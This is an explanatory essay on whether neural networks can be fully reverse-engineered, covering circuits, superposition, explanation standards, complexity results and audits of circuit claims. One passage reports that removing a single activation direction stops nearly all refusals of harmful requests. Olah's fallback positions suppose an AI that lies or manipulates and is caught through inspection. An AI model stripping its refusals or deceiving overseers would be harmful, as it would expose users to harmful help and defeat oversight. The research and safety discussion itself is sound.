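# Whether neural networks can be fully reverse-engineered, and how the effort compares with studying biological systems

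## What it would mean to explain a whole neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure sets automatically. The largest language models have trillions of them. An engineer can read every parameter in a model and still have no idea how it translates a sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's weights and internal activity produce its outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, an informal version of a program written for people to read. Researchers disagree about whether this aim is achievable for a whole network and about what achieving it would mean.

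### How a network computes

A network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called layers. For an image, the first list holds the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Each layer consists of units called neurons, a name borrowed from biology. A neuron multiplies each value it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. In many networks this function leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero:

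activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are values from the previous layer, and the w's and b are parameters. The result is the neuron's activation. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

Language models also have attention heads, which carry information between tokens (words or pieces of words). The model keeps a separate list of numbers for each token in the text, and neurons process one token's list at a time. For each token, an attention head computes how much to draw on each earlier token and copies over a weighted mixture of their information. Some heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If "Harry Potter" appears earlier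 in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" a likely continuation the next time "Harry" appears.

Training starts from random parameters. The procedure runs the network on examples, computes a number called the loss that measures how bad the outputs are, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes those changes. After many repetitions, the network performs the task. Nobody writes down a method for the task, and nothing in the procedure favours parameters that people can read. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah pointed out that no human knew how to directly write a program that classifies images or translates text accurately, though networks did both. Olah said that if someone had found a binary with those abilities on the internet in 2012, everybody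 would have rushed to reverse engineer it.

### Parameters as a compiled program

The word "binary" there comes from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, with named variables and some visible organisation, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run and that people can barely read. A reverse engineer has only the binary and tries to recover something like the source. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) matches the parts of the two systems:

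| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron, or a combination of neurons |

Neural networks have no equivalent of source code. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) describes training as going straight from an objective to parameters, and the goal of mechanistic interpretability as turning those parameters into something like source code.

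A black-and-white image of only ten by ten pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, about 10³⁰, so nobody can understand a network by trying every input. Programs also have enormous input spaces, but programmers understand them because the code is a compact description that covers every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behavior. Olah considered the objection that only realistic inputs matter and replied that these also vary in a huge number of ways, since a new object could enter any photograph from any side.

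The "source code" of a neural network would probably not look like Python. Olah considers the weights to be the code already, but they lack context. A reader can't understand y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent, or a weight between two neurons without knowing what the neurons represent.

The analogy with software makes networks seem easier to reverse-engineer in one respect. Software usually stores one thing in each memory location, partly for programmers' convenience and partly because hardware handles it efficiently, and this helps reverse engineers. Training has no programmer whose convenience would favor such a layout. Olah thought that the fixed function inside each neuron often pushes training toward neurons with a single meaning, much as a processor that operates on bytes pushes software toward storing one thing in each byte, but he acknowledged that many neurons do not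 fit this pattern.

In the 2023 talk, Olah complained that people tend to treat interpretability as either trivial or hopeless, when it could be "merely very hard but not impossible". He said that any interesting real network is probably harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, would be for someone who knew nothing about it. But he added that biology is difficult too, and nobody concludes from this that cells are impossible to understand.

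These comparisons make the claim reasonable but do little to establish it. People wrote the Linux kernel, so a reverse engineer knows that an understandable account of it existed before anyone compiled it. Nobody knows whether such an account exists for a trained network. The cell is a closer comparison because nobody designed it either, but biologists have learned an enormous amount about cells without completely explaining one. The cell is therefore a better precedent for steady partial progress than for a complete explanation. Olah himself proposed working gradually, by understanding small portions of a network rigorously and expanding outwards from them.

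### Features, circuits and superposition

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation in progress, that the network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a car. It can correspond to a single neuron or to a "direction", meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

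One neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars. It takes input from neurons in the previous layer that respond to windows and to wheels. InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every location in an image, so each connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, with one entry for each relative position. The excitatory weights are towards the top of the grid for the window detector and towards the bottom for the wheel detector, so the car neuron is most active when there are windows above wheels. The grids amount to a definition of a car, but only for someone who knows what the connected neurons respond to, and not just their index numbers.

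That definition is only as reliable as the labels on the window and wheel detectors, which have to be checked against the layer before them, and so on back to the pixels. Researchers often get a provisional label by feature visualisation, in which a computer starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. Olah compared the resulting pictures to variable names. They are useful and carry some evidence, but being confident about a neuron requires a much more detailed investigation.

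In the layer after the car detector, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, where they had expected another car neuron. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. Another polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make a network harder to explain, because if one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

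Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. This is possible because a space with n dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, though only n that are exactly so. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, a later layer can use the overall pattern to distinguish them, and the network needs one fewer neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasted superposition with the convenient ideal of one neuron for the colour red and another for a left-facing curve. According to Olah's summary of the results, the paper's small artificial networks packed features more tightly when the features were rarer, fitting up to five into two dimensions. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large networks, and Cammarata's *Neural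 Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) rejects both it and the original reading of the car circuit.

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Defining it as a property that people can name excludes anything in the network that people do not understand. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah preferred to define features as whatever independent units a network's activity breaks down into, but admitted that this is fuzzy. The fuzziness may matter little for a partial explanation, but without an agreed list of parts, it is harder to assess a claim to have explained every part.

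### Three standards for a full explanation

In October 2026 Cammarata wrote that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Some of that gap is a disagreement about evidence, but much of it is probably because "understand" can mean labelling a network's parts, rebuilding them, or deriving the network's behaviour from them.

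Labelling is the least demanding form of explanation. Researchers describe what each neuron or feature responds to. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test such descriptions on language models by using them to predict a neuron's activations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, proposes a tougher test, replacing the network's real activations with the predicted ones and seeing whether its performance suffers.

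*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a sceptical essay from 2024, spells out the labelling approach's assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. The car detector suggests why this might be false. The labels "window", "wheel" and "car" omit the fact that the windows go on top, which is in the weights. A label that is usually right can also be wrong in rare cases. Olah and colleagues ran seven kinds of test on InceptionV1's curve detectors and still could not fully rule out that some other stimulus occasionally activates them.

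Rebuilding part of the network is a stricter test. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described taking a network with every weight set to zero, writing in the weights by hand, and splicing the result into the original in place of the part it imitates. Olah called this "a very high standard for understanding systems". If the explanation of how the part works is wrong, the copy should fail. Within InceptionV1, his group attempted such a rebuild in most detail for the curve detectors.

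But a replacement can also do the same job by a different method. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of very small networks, one of which has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers designed a network for the same task by hand, and it reached 99%. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to anything in their design, and they regard the trained network as unexplained. The higher accuracy itself suggests that the design is not a faithful account of the trained network, since a faithful account has to include the network's mistakes.

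The strictest standard is a description from which people can derive what the network will do on untried inputs. In its strongest form, this would be a proof covering every input. Olah said safety researchers most want a statement of roughly this kind, that the model will never deliberately do X in any situation it could face, and described it as a distant guiding star. ARC asks for something narrower, an estimate of the network's average performance over a specified range of inputs. That estimate has to follow from the network's structure, not from running the network on a sample of inputs and counting the errors.

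ARC uses a method it calls surprise accounting to decide whether such an estimate amounts to full understanding. The method adds bits for each check on the parameters that could have come out differently, and for any part of the network's accuracy that remains surprising afterwards. The understanding is full if the total is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC's simplest example is a network with 10 parameters that picks out the smaller of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation uses 14 bits to record the signs and rough sizes of parameters, 4 bits to compare slopes in four regions of the input space, and about 22 bits to confirm that slopes nearly cancel in two more. ARC judged that the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation involved.

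This region-by-region method does not carry over to deep networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon contain far more information than the weights themselves. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

Prediction alone is not enough, because an exact copy of a network predicts its output on every input but explains nothing. Complete reverse engineering therefore has to explain every part of the network in terms people can understand, and the explanation has to reproduce or predict the network's behaviour. It is hard to say how much of that explanation one person must be able to hold in mind. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that no human could hold all the detail that a modern AI system learns from the world. The commenter also argued that looking up the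 relevant detail for each question would not solve this, because a perfect answer also requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. The essay itself concedes that "full understanding" has no watertight definition, and reports that every existing technique scored zero on the strongest measures its author and colleagues could devise.

### Existence, cost and priority

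Debates about interpretability often conflate three separate questions: whether a complete explanation exists, what finding it would require, and whether finding it is the best use of researchers' time.

A neural network's parameters are a complete and finite description of it, but it is unclear whether there is also a complete description that people can understand. If there is none, more effort will not produce one.

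Explaining a whole network can take an impractical amount of work even if an explanation exists. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah put the largest carefully understood circuit at about 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models already had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. Olah was still optimistic, partly because recurring patterns can greatly simplify a network and partly because society might pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough. The amount of work also depends on how much of what researchers learn about one network applies to others. Olah and colleagues conjectured that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but called their evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if the conjecture is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

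Whether to prioritize a complete explanation depends on how the effort compares with other work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends choosing projects by their contribution to a concrete safety goal and checking progress on a measurable task. Someone could accept this recommendation and still believe that a complete explanation exists. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* grants that full understanding might not be possible but defends pursuing it, arguing that the benefits would justify the risk of failure.

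A partial explanation could still be useful. In 2021 Olah described a series of fallback positions to 80,000 Hours. In the best case, people would understand everything inside a very powerful AI system and could be confident that it was not lying to them or manipulating them. If that is too optimistic, they might still understand important parts, such as the one that handles social reasoning, well enough to tell whether the system is being manipulative at a given moment. Even this may require understanding the rest of the system, because judging it by one part is only safe if nothing outside that part can produce the same behaviour. Olah warned in 2023 that unknown behaviours could always appear suddenly unless researchers understood how features overlap.

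Failing that, researchers can inspect a system with some chance of catching its problems, but no guarantee of catching every problem of a given type. Olah likened this to a mulligan, a golfer's second try at a bad shot, because developers who spot a dangerous system in time can start again. Even if they could not rely on the method for the final, most powerful system, the problems it found in earlier systems would give society some idea of how common such problems were becoming.

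## What theory says about whether a full explanation exists and can be checked

The simplest argument that a complete explanation is possible is that anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight, record every activation and rerun the same computation as often as they like. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that nothing about the learning process is hidden, because engineers choose the equations that govern training and can record every quantity during it. They think the obstacle is complexity, and that scientists in few other fields have such complete access to what they study.

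Full access to a network gives researchers all the data an explanation could need, but it doesn't show that a useful explanation exists. An exact copy of the weights explains nothing by itself. A useful explanation has to be much shorter than the weights, or at least organised so that people can find what they need in it.

Mathematicians can state this question precisely using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of data. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Researchers can prove that a short description exists by finding one, but a failed search proves very little.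 If some network has no short explanation, they will probably never be able to show it this way.

A short description of a network can also fail to explain it. Suppose a network learns to add from sums generated by a ten-line script. The script, the training code and the random seed fit on a few pages and together reproduce every weight, but they don't explain how the network adds. For a large language model, this recipe is also long, because it includes the training text. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 32 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about 7 terabytes.

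However, only the computation needs a short description. An explanation doesn't have to reproduce the exact weights, since some of the randomness in the starting parameters presumably survives training without affecting what the network does.

### How much room stored facts take up

Facts are the clearest example of something in a network that can't be compressed. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from general principles, so a model that gets it right must store the date in its weights in some form. Any explanation that predicts the model's answer must also contain the date.

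Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many such facts fit into a network. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They turned these details into short English biographies and trained language models on them from scratch. Because the details were random, they knew how many bits of information the biographies contained, and could calculate how many a model must hold to recall the biographies as accurately as it did. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models held about 2 bits per parameter, over a wide range of sizes and shapes. After 100 exposures, they held about 1 bit per parameter.

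Other set-ups give other figures. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and very small networks, and arrived at about 0.8. Applied to a model with 7 billion parameters, the three estimates give:

| Measurement | Material memorised | Bits per parameter | Total bits | Length as plain text |
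|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 5.6 billion | 117 million words |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 | 14 billion | 290 million words |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion | 525 million words |

The last column assumes eight bits per character and six characters per word, counting the space. At that rate, the middle estimate of 14 billion bits would fill about 2,900 books of 100,000 words each. English prose would take more space because it carries less information per character. The sample biography that Allen-Zhu and Li print uses 54 words to state about 48 bits of random details about an invented person. In that style, 14 billion bits would take about 16 billion words. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together have about 20 billion words, and believe that these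 contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

These figures are rough upper limits. Morris and colleagues tabulated capacities for networks of up to about 7 million parameters, so applying their figure to 7 billion is a thousandfold extrapolation. Real training data are also much messier than lists of invented people, so a real model could store far fewer facts than these limits allow. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures.

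A model can be described more briefly than by listing its weights in full. Allen-Zhu and Li could round each parameter to 8 bits without losing any stored knowledge, though rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. These measurements give no reason to think that a model that stores many facts could be described in the length of a book.

General skills may be easier to compress than facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked many models 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. Among 100 models with downloadable weights and known release dates, newer models did not score measurably higher than older ones of the same size. On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, developers have been reaching the same scores with fewer and fewer parameters. Li concludes that procedural skills such as reasoning and parsing can be compressed but facts can't. This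 is evidence about how small a model can be, not how short an explanation can be, but it gives some reason to hope that the skills have much shorter descriptions than the weights that now implement them.

A full explanation would then naturally consist of a general mechanism plus a look-up table. A programmer can understand a telephone directory program without memorising any numbers, because the entries are readable and do nothing except supply numbers. Similarly, the explanation of a network would be complete if researchers could decode every entry in its table, including the false ones behind its mistakes, and show that the entries only supply facts. It would be very long, and people would consult it but never read it through. If researchers explained the retrieval mechanism but left the table undecoded, the explanation would be partial, because nobody could use it to predict the network's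 answers.

Networks may not separate the two neatly. Allen-Zhu and Li infer from the high storage density that knowledge must be stored very compactly across all layers. An entry in the table could also be a rule, such as "behave differently when this phrase appears", which a safety researcher would not want to accept as just another entry.

### Different mechanisms behind the same behaviour

Even a compact explanation that fits everything a network does might be the wrong one, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, found a clear example in Pythia-160m, a small language model with ten versions trained from different random seeds. In one test, the versions completed sentences like "After Ann and Bob sat down, Bob handed the menu to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once.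 All ten were 91 to 99% accurate.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads that carry the answer at the last word. They ran a model on one sentence and replaced the outputs of some heads with their outputs on a second sentence that calls for a different name. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this made the model switch to the second sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. A single head was sufficient in two versions. Four versions needed two heads, three needed three, and the smallest sufficient set that the search found in the last version had five.

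This is a serious problem for anyone who can only observe behaviour, but much less of one for researchers who have the weights and can look at each version separately. He and colleagues also built two tiny networks that were wired differently but had exactly the same input-output relation at a chosen delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay could distinguish them, but recording one interior unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

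A harder problem is that the same network can have several explanations. If researchers accept any circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, or any algorithm that passes a given set of interventions, more than one candidate can pass. Many algorithms can match the same network, and several different parts of the network can match the same algorithm equally well.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. A network may contain a main circuit and a backup, each sufficient on its own, and a complete account would list both. Two explanations that make the same predictions about every possible intervention may also differ only in wording. If their predictions differ for some intervention, researchers can carry it out and compare the result with each prediction. This reply seems right, but it means that an explanation that has passed a few tests may still have undiscovered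 alternatives.

The other reply is that under some conditions there is only one answer. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) consider a network that learns to classify inputs generated from a set of underlying variables. They prove that if the network has at least as many neurons as independent directions relevant to the labels, the best solution represents those directions linearly. With fewer neurons, the best solution generally distorts them non-linearly.

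Recovering the individual variables takes further assumptions. It is possible if only a few variables are active at once and no two such combinations look the same after compression. A method like a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, may then find them. But the theorem assumes that the variables have a simple relation to the labels and that the network has reached the best possible solution. It also covers only the variables a network represents, so researchers would still have to work out the computation that connects them.

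### Matching any algorithm to any network

Tests of a proposed algorithm can be too easy to pass. A common one is causal abstraction, which treats a network as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. Suppose a network receives four items and answers yes if the left pair and the right pair are both equal or both unequal. A researcher might hypothesize that it first computes whether the left pair is equal. To test this, the researcher runs the network on one input and replaces the activations thought to encode whether the left pair is equal with those from a run on another input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

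The researcher also needs an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most studies use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

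- The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as strings of text do.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because a sufficiently powerful map can recover the original input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activations to values that produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues argue that the second and third assumptions are close to true in practice, though they acknowledge exceptions.

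The experiments go beyond the theorem's last assumption. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of supplying the unrepeated name. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. An untrained model contains no algorithm for choosing names, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

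One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy followed the model's real performance during training much more closely. But other researchers have found concepts that networks appear to represent non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues say they also favour linear maps intuitively in this case but cannot justify the preference formally.

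Testing the map on new inputs also helps. The non-linear map failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees that some map exists for the whole list of inputs, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample.

A further remedy, which follows from the compression argument, is to count the map as part of the explanation. An elaborate map then makes the explanation longer, and if the map can do the task by itself, the network adds nothing. But researchers have not agreed on how to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. The result is a good reason to distrust a perfect score from a powerful map, but a much weaker reason to doubt findings that rest on simple maps and hold up on unfamiliar inputs.

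### Finding the smallest circuit

Finding an explanation may also take too long, even if one exists and the tests for it are sound. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets of neurons, and in principle any of them could be the circuit behind a behaviour. A network with 300 neurons has more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether an algorithm could avoid this search. They worked with multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of most language models. One of their problems is to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given limit, that produces the same output as the whole network on one particular input when all the other neurons are removed. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. An algorithm that solved every case efficiently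 could also be used to solve a large family of other hard problems efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder in this sense, partly because confirming a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on any input. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Settling for a circuit close to the smallest doesn't remove the difficulty either, because Adolfi and colleagues proved that several kinds of approximation are also intractable.

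These worst-case results mean that no efficient method works on every network, but they don't show that the networks people train are hard cases. Training might produce structure that makes the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, although they think the evidence so far points the other way. They also note that researchers can translate the single-input problem into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing software often solves well.

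A less demanding goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues define as one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. This is easy to do by removing neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks, provided that it doesn't survive the removal of every neuron. The neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour is essential to the circuit that was left just before. That circuit may still include many unnecessary neurons, and it may fail on other inputs. They suggest that existing automated methods mostly find circuits of this kind, which would explain why the results often look faithful on the test data but fail on other data.

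The most important reply is probably that a good explanation doesn't need the smallest circuit. Size is only a stand-in for how easily people can follow the explanation, so a slightly larger circuit with a clear organisation could be better. The results still rule out a general-purpose tool that reliably finds the smallest circuit in any network in a reasonable time, unless NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt.

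Understanding brains involves the same kind of difficulty. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) shows that, even with a full description of a neural circuit, it is PSPACE-hard to find the smallest set of neurons that is enough for a behaviour with all the others switched off. PSPACE-hardness is at least as bad as NP-hardness, and it also applies to finding a set within a certain factor of the smallest. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, likewise prove that a computational obstacle to understanding cognition through circuits would remain even if many practical ones disappeared. The formal models in this work differ from those for artificial networks, so the results can't rank the two systems by difficulty, but complexity theory gives no reason to think a brain would be easier.

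### The price of confirming a claim

Researchers can run only finitely many tests of a claim about a mechanism. A theory by He and colleagues gives the number of tests required for any claim that some quantity computed from a network's mechanism lies above or below a threshold. An example is the claim that at most two attention heads are enough to carry the answer.

The theory starts with all the mechanisms for which the claim would be false. The researcher has a set of possible experiments, each of which changes something in the network and records something else. For a given false alternative, some experiments are more informative than others. The average evidence that one trial provides against the alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which measures on a logarithmic scale how differently the two mechanisms make the experiment turn out. The researcher divides the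 trials among the experiments in the way that works best against the most stubborn alternative. The resulting evidence per trial is the information distance, D*:

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of ( Σₐ wₐ × KL(Pₐ under θ ‖ Pₐ under θ′) ) ]

Here θ is the network's real mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, wₐ is the share of trials given to experiment a, and Pₐ is the probability of each outcome of that experiment.

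If D* is zero, some false alternative gives the same results in every available experiment, or results as close as one likes. No amount of data can then settle the claim, in the sense that any test that wrongly asserts the claim with probability at most α will also assert it with probability at most α when it is true.

If D* is greater than zero, the claim is testable. To keep the risk of a false assertion down to α, the researcher needs evidence of at least log(1/α) on average, using natural logarithms. Each trial supplies at most D* against the most stubborn alternative, so the average number of trials is at least:

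log(1/α) / D*

With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, log(1/α) is about 3.0, so the researcher needs at least 3.0/0.01 = 300 trials on average. If D* were a hundred times smaller, the minimum would be 30,000.

For claims about circuits, D* falls with the square of the distance to the threshold. Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of heads works more than 90% of the time. The formula gives a minimum of about 180 trials if the true rate is 95%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%.

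He and colleagues found that a more casual approach leads to many errors. They simulated researchers who estimate success rates from a sample of prompts and take the circuit size directly from the estimates. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, these researchers endorsed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

The group then tried the theory on seven language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were supplying the unrepeated name, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. Before testing each claim, the researchers recorded it, along with the candidate sets of heads and the number of interventions they expected to need. They audited 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified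 claims.

Certifying that no smaller set would work took many more interventions, because it meant ruling out every one. Ruling out all the single heads of a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. The researchers could certify the exact size of the smallest circuit in six of the 16 combinations of model and task.

They also certified that removing one direction from the activations is enough to stop most refusals in each of the five models that refused most harmful requests. This required no more than 120 to 200 interventions per model. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of harmful requests, down from 65 to 91%.

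These audits are good evidence that researchers can establish particular claims about fairly large models, with known error rates. But a certified claim falls far short of explaining a network. "At most two heads suffice" identifies where the answer to one kind of question passes at the last word, but not what those heads compute or how earlier parts of the network prepared the information for them. At a threshold of 90%, the claim can be true even if the swap fails on nearly a tenth of the prompts, and the guarantee covers only prompts from the same source as the tested ones. Someone also has to think of each claim before it can be tested, and the theory doesn't include a list of claims that would together explain a network completely.

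In a long list of claims, a small fraction would take much of the effort. Across the checkpoints of the ten Pythia versions, the most demanding 1% of claims accounted for 54% of the total minimum effort. The share of claims that remain out of reach falls no faster than the inverse square root of the effort allowed per claim, so halving that share takes at least four times the effort per claim. The list would also stop being valid with further training. In one version, accuracy at supplying names stayed between 94 and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single attention head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

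These demands apply even with complete access to the weights. He and colleagues point out that open weights reduce the work of testing but don't remove the need for it, because there are too many prompts to try them all. A mathematical proof from the weights could avoid the need to sample prompts, but researchers have produced such proofs only for very small networks.

### What a theory of learning could supply

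Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics. They point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, to limits such as infinitely wide layers, and to simple laws that relate a model's size to its performance. They acknowledge that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error and that theory has little role in everyday practice.

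The theory they have in mind would predict averages and other coarse statistics of training and of the finished network. They say it shouldn't try to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world. In their analogy, learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability would be its biology.

Such a theory of learning could still help with the problems in this section. Interpretability researchers often assume that networks represent features linearly, and Zhou and Klindt assume that training finds the best possible solution. If the theory showed when these assumptions hold, researchers would know which alignment maps to trust and when to expect a unique answer. Simon and colleagues also hope to explain why different networks end up with similar representations, which would help researchers judge how much of their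 work on one model applies to another.

A statistical theory would be a poor guide to the details of a particular network. The ten Pythia versions share an architecture and a training procedure and differ only in their random seeds, yet the number of heads that carry the answer varies from one to about five. A good theory might predict how often each number occurs, but researchers would still have to experiment on a given model's internals to find out which heads carry the answer.

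## Small networks that have been taken apart almost completely

Researchers have explained a few small networks, and a few parts of larger ones, in far more detail than any large model. These cases are the best evidence that full explanations exist, but the strength of that evidence depends on how researchers tested the explanations. The easiest test to pass is to disable everything the explanation leaves out and check whether the behaviour remains. A much harder test is to work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples.

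### Circuits that work on their own

In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild*, probably the best-known early attempt to explain a behaviour of a real language model. They studied GPT-2 small, a model of about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The task was indirect object identification, which He and colleagues later gave to the Pythia models. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

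Wang and colleagues traced the answer to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some early heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Middle heads pass this information to the last word, where it steers later heads away from "John". These later heads, called name movers, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which do little until someone removes the main ones, and two heads that make the correct answer less likely.

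To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences that contained three different names. The circuit kept 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. That is a good result for 26 heads, but the account doesn't explain the neuron layers, which kept running throughout the test. Knowing that a head "moves names" also doesn't explain what each of its roughly 200,000 parameters does.

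The researchers also checked whether the circuit was complete. If it is, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do the same damage. They searched for sets of heads that would fail this check and found some for which the damage differed greatly. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, later found that scores like the 87% depend heavily on apparently minor choices of method, such as whether researchers remove whole heads or only the connections between them.

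### Networks trained to have few connections

Ordinary networks are hard to describe in finer detail than whole heads, because nearly every unit connects to nearly every other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid this problem by training new networks with very few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. They trained the networks on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code.

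For each task, a search algorithm removed as many nodes as it could while keeping the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. A node is a single neuron or channel through which a layer reads or writes information, and removing it means fixing it at its average value. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary (dense) network that predicted code equally well.

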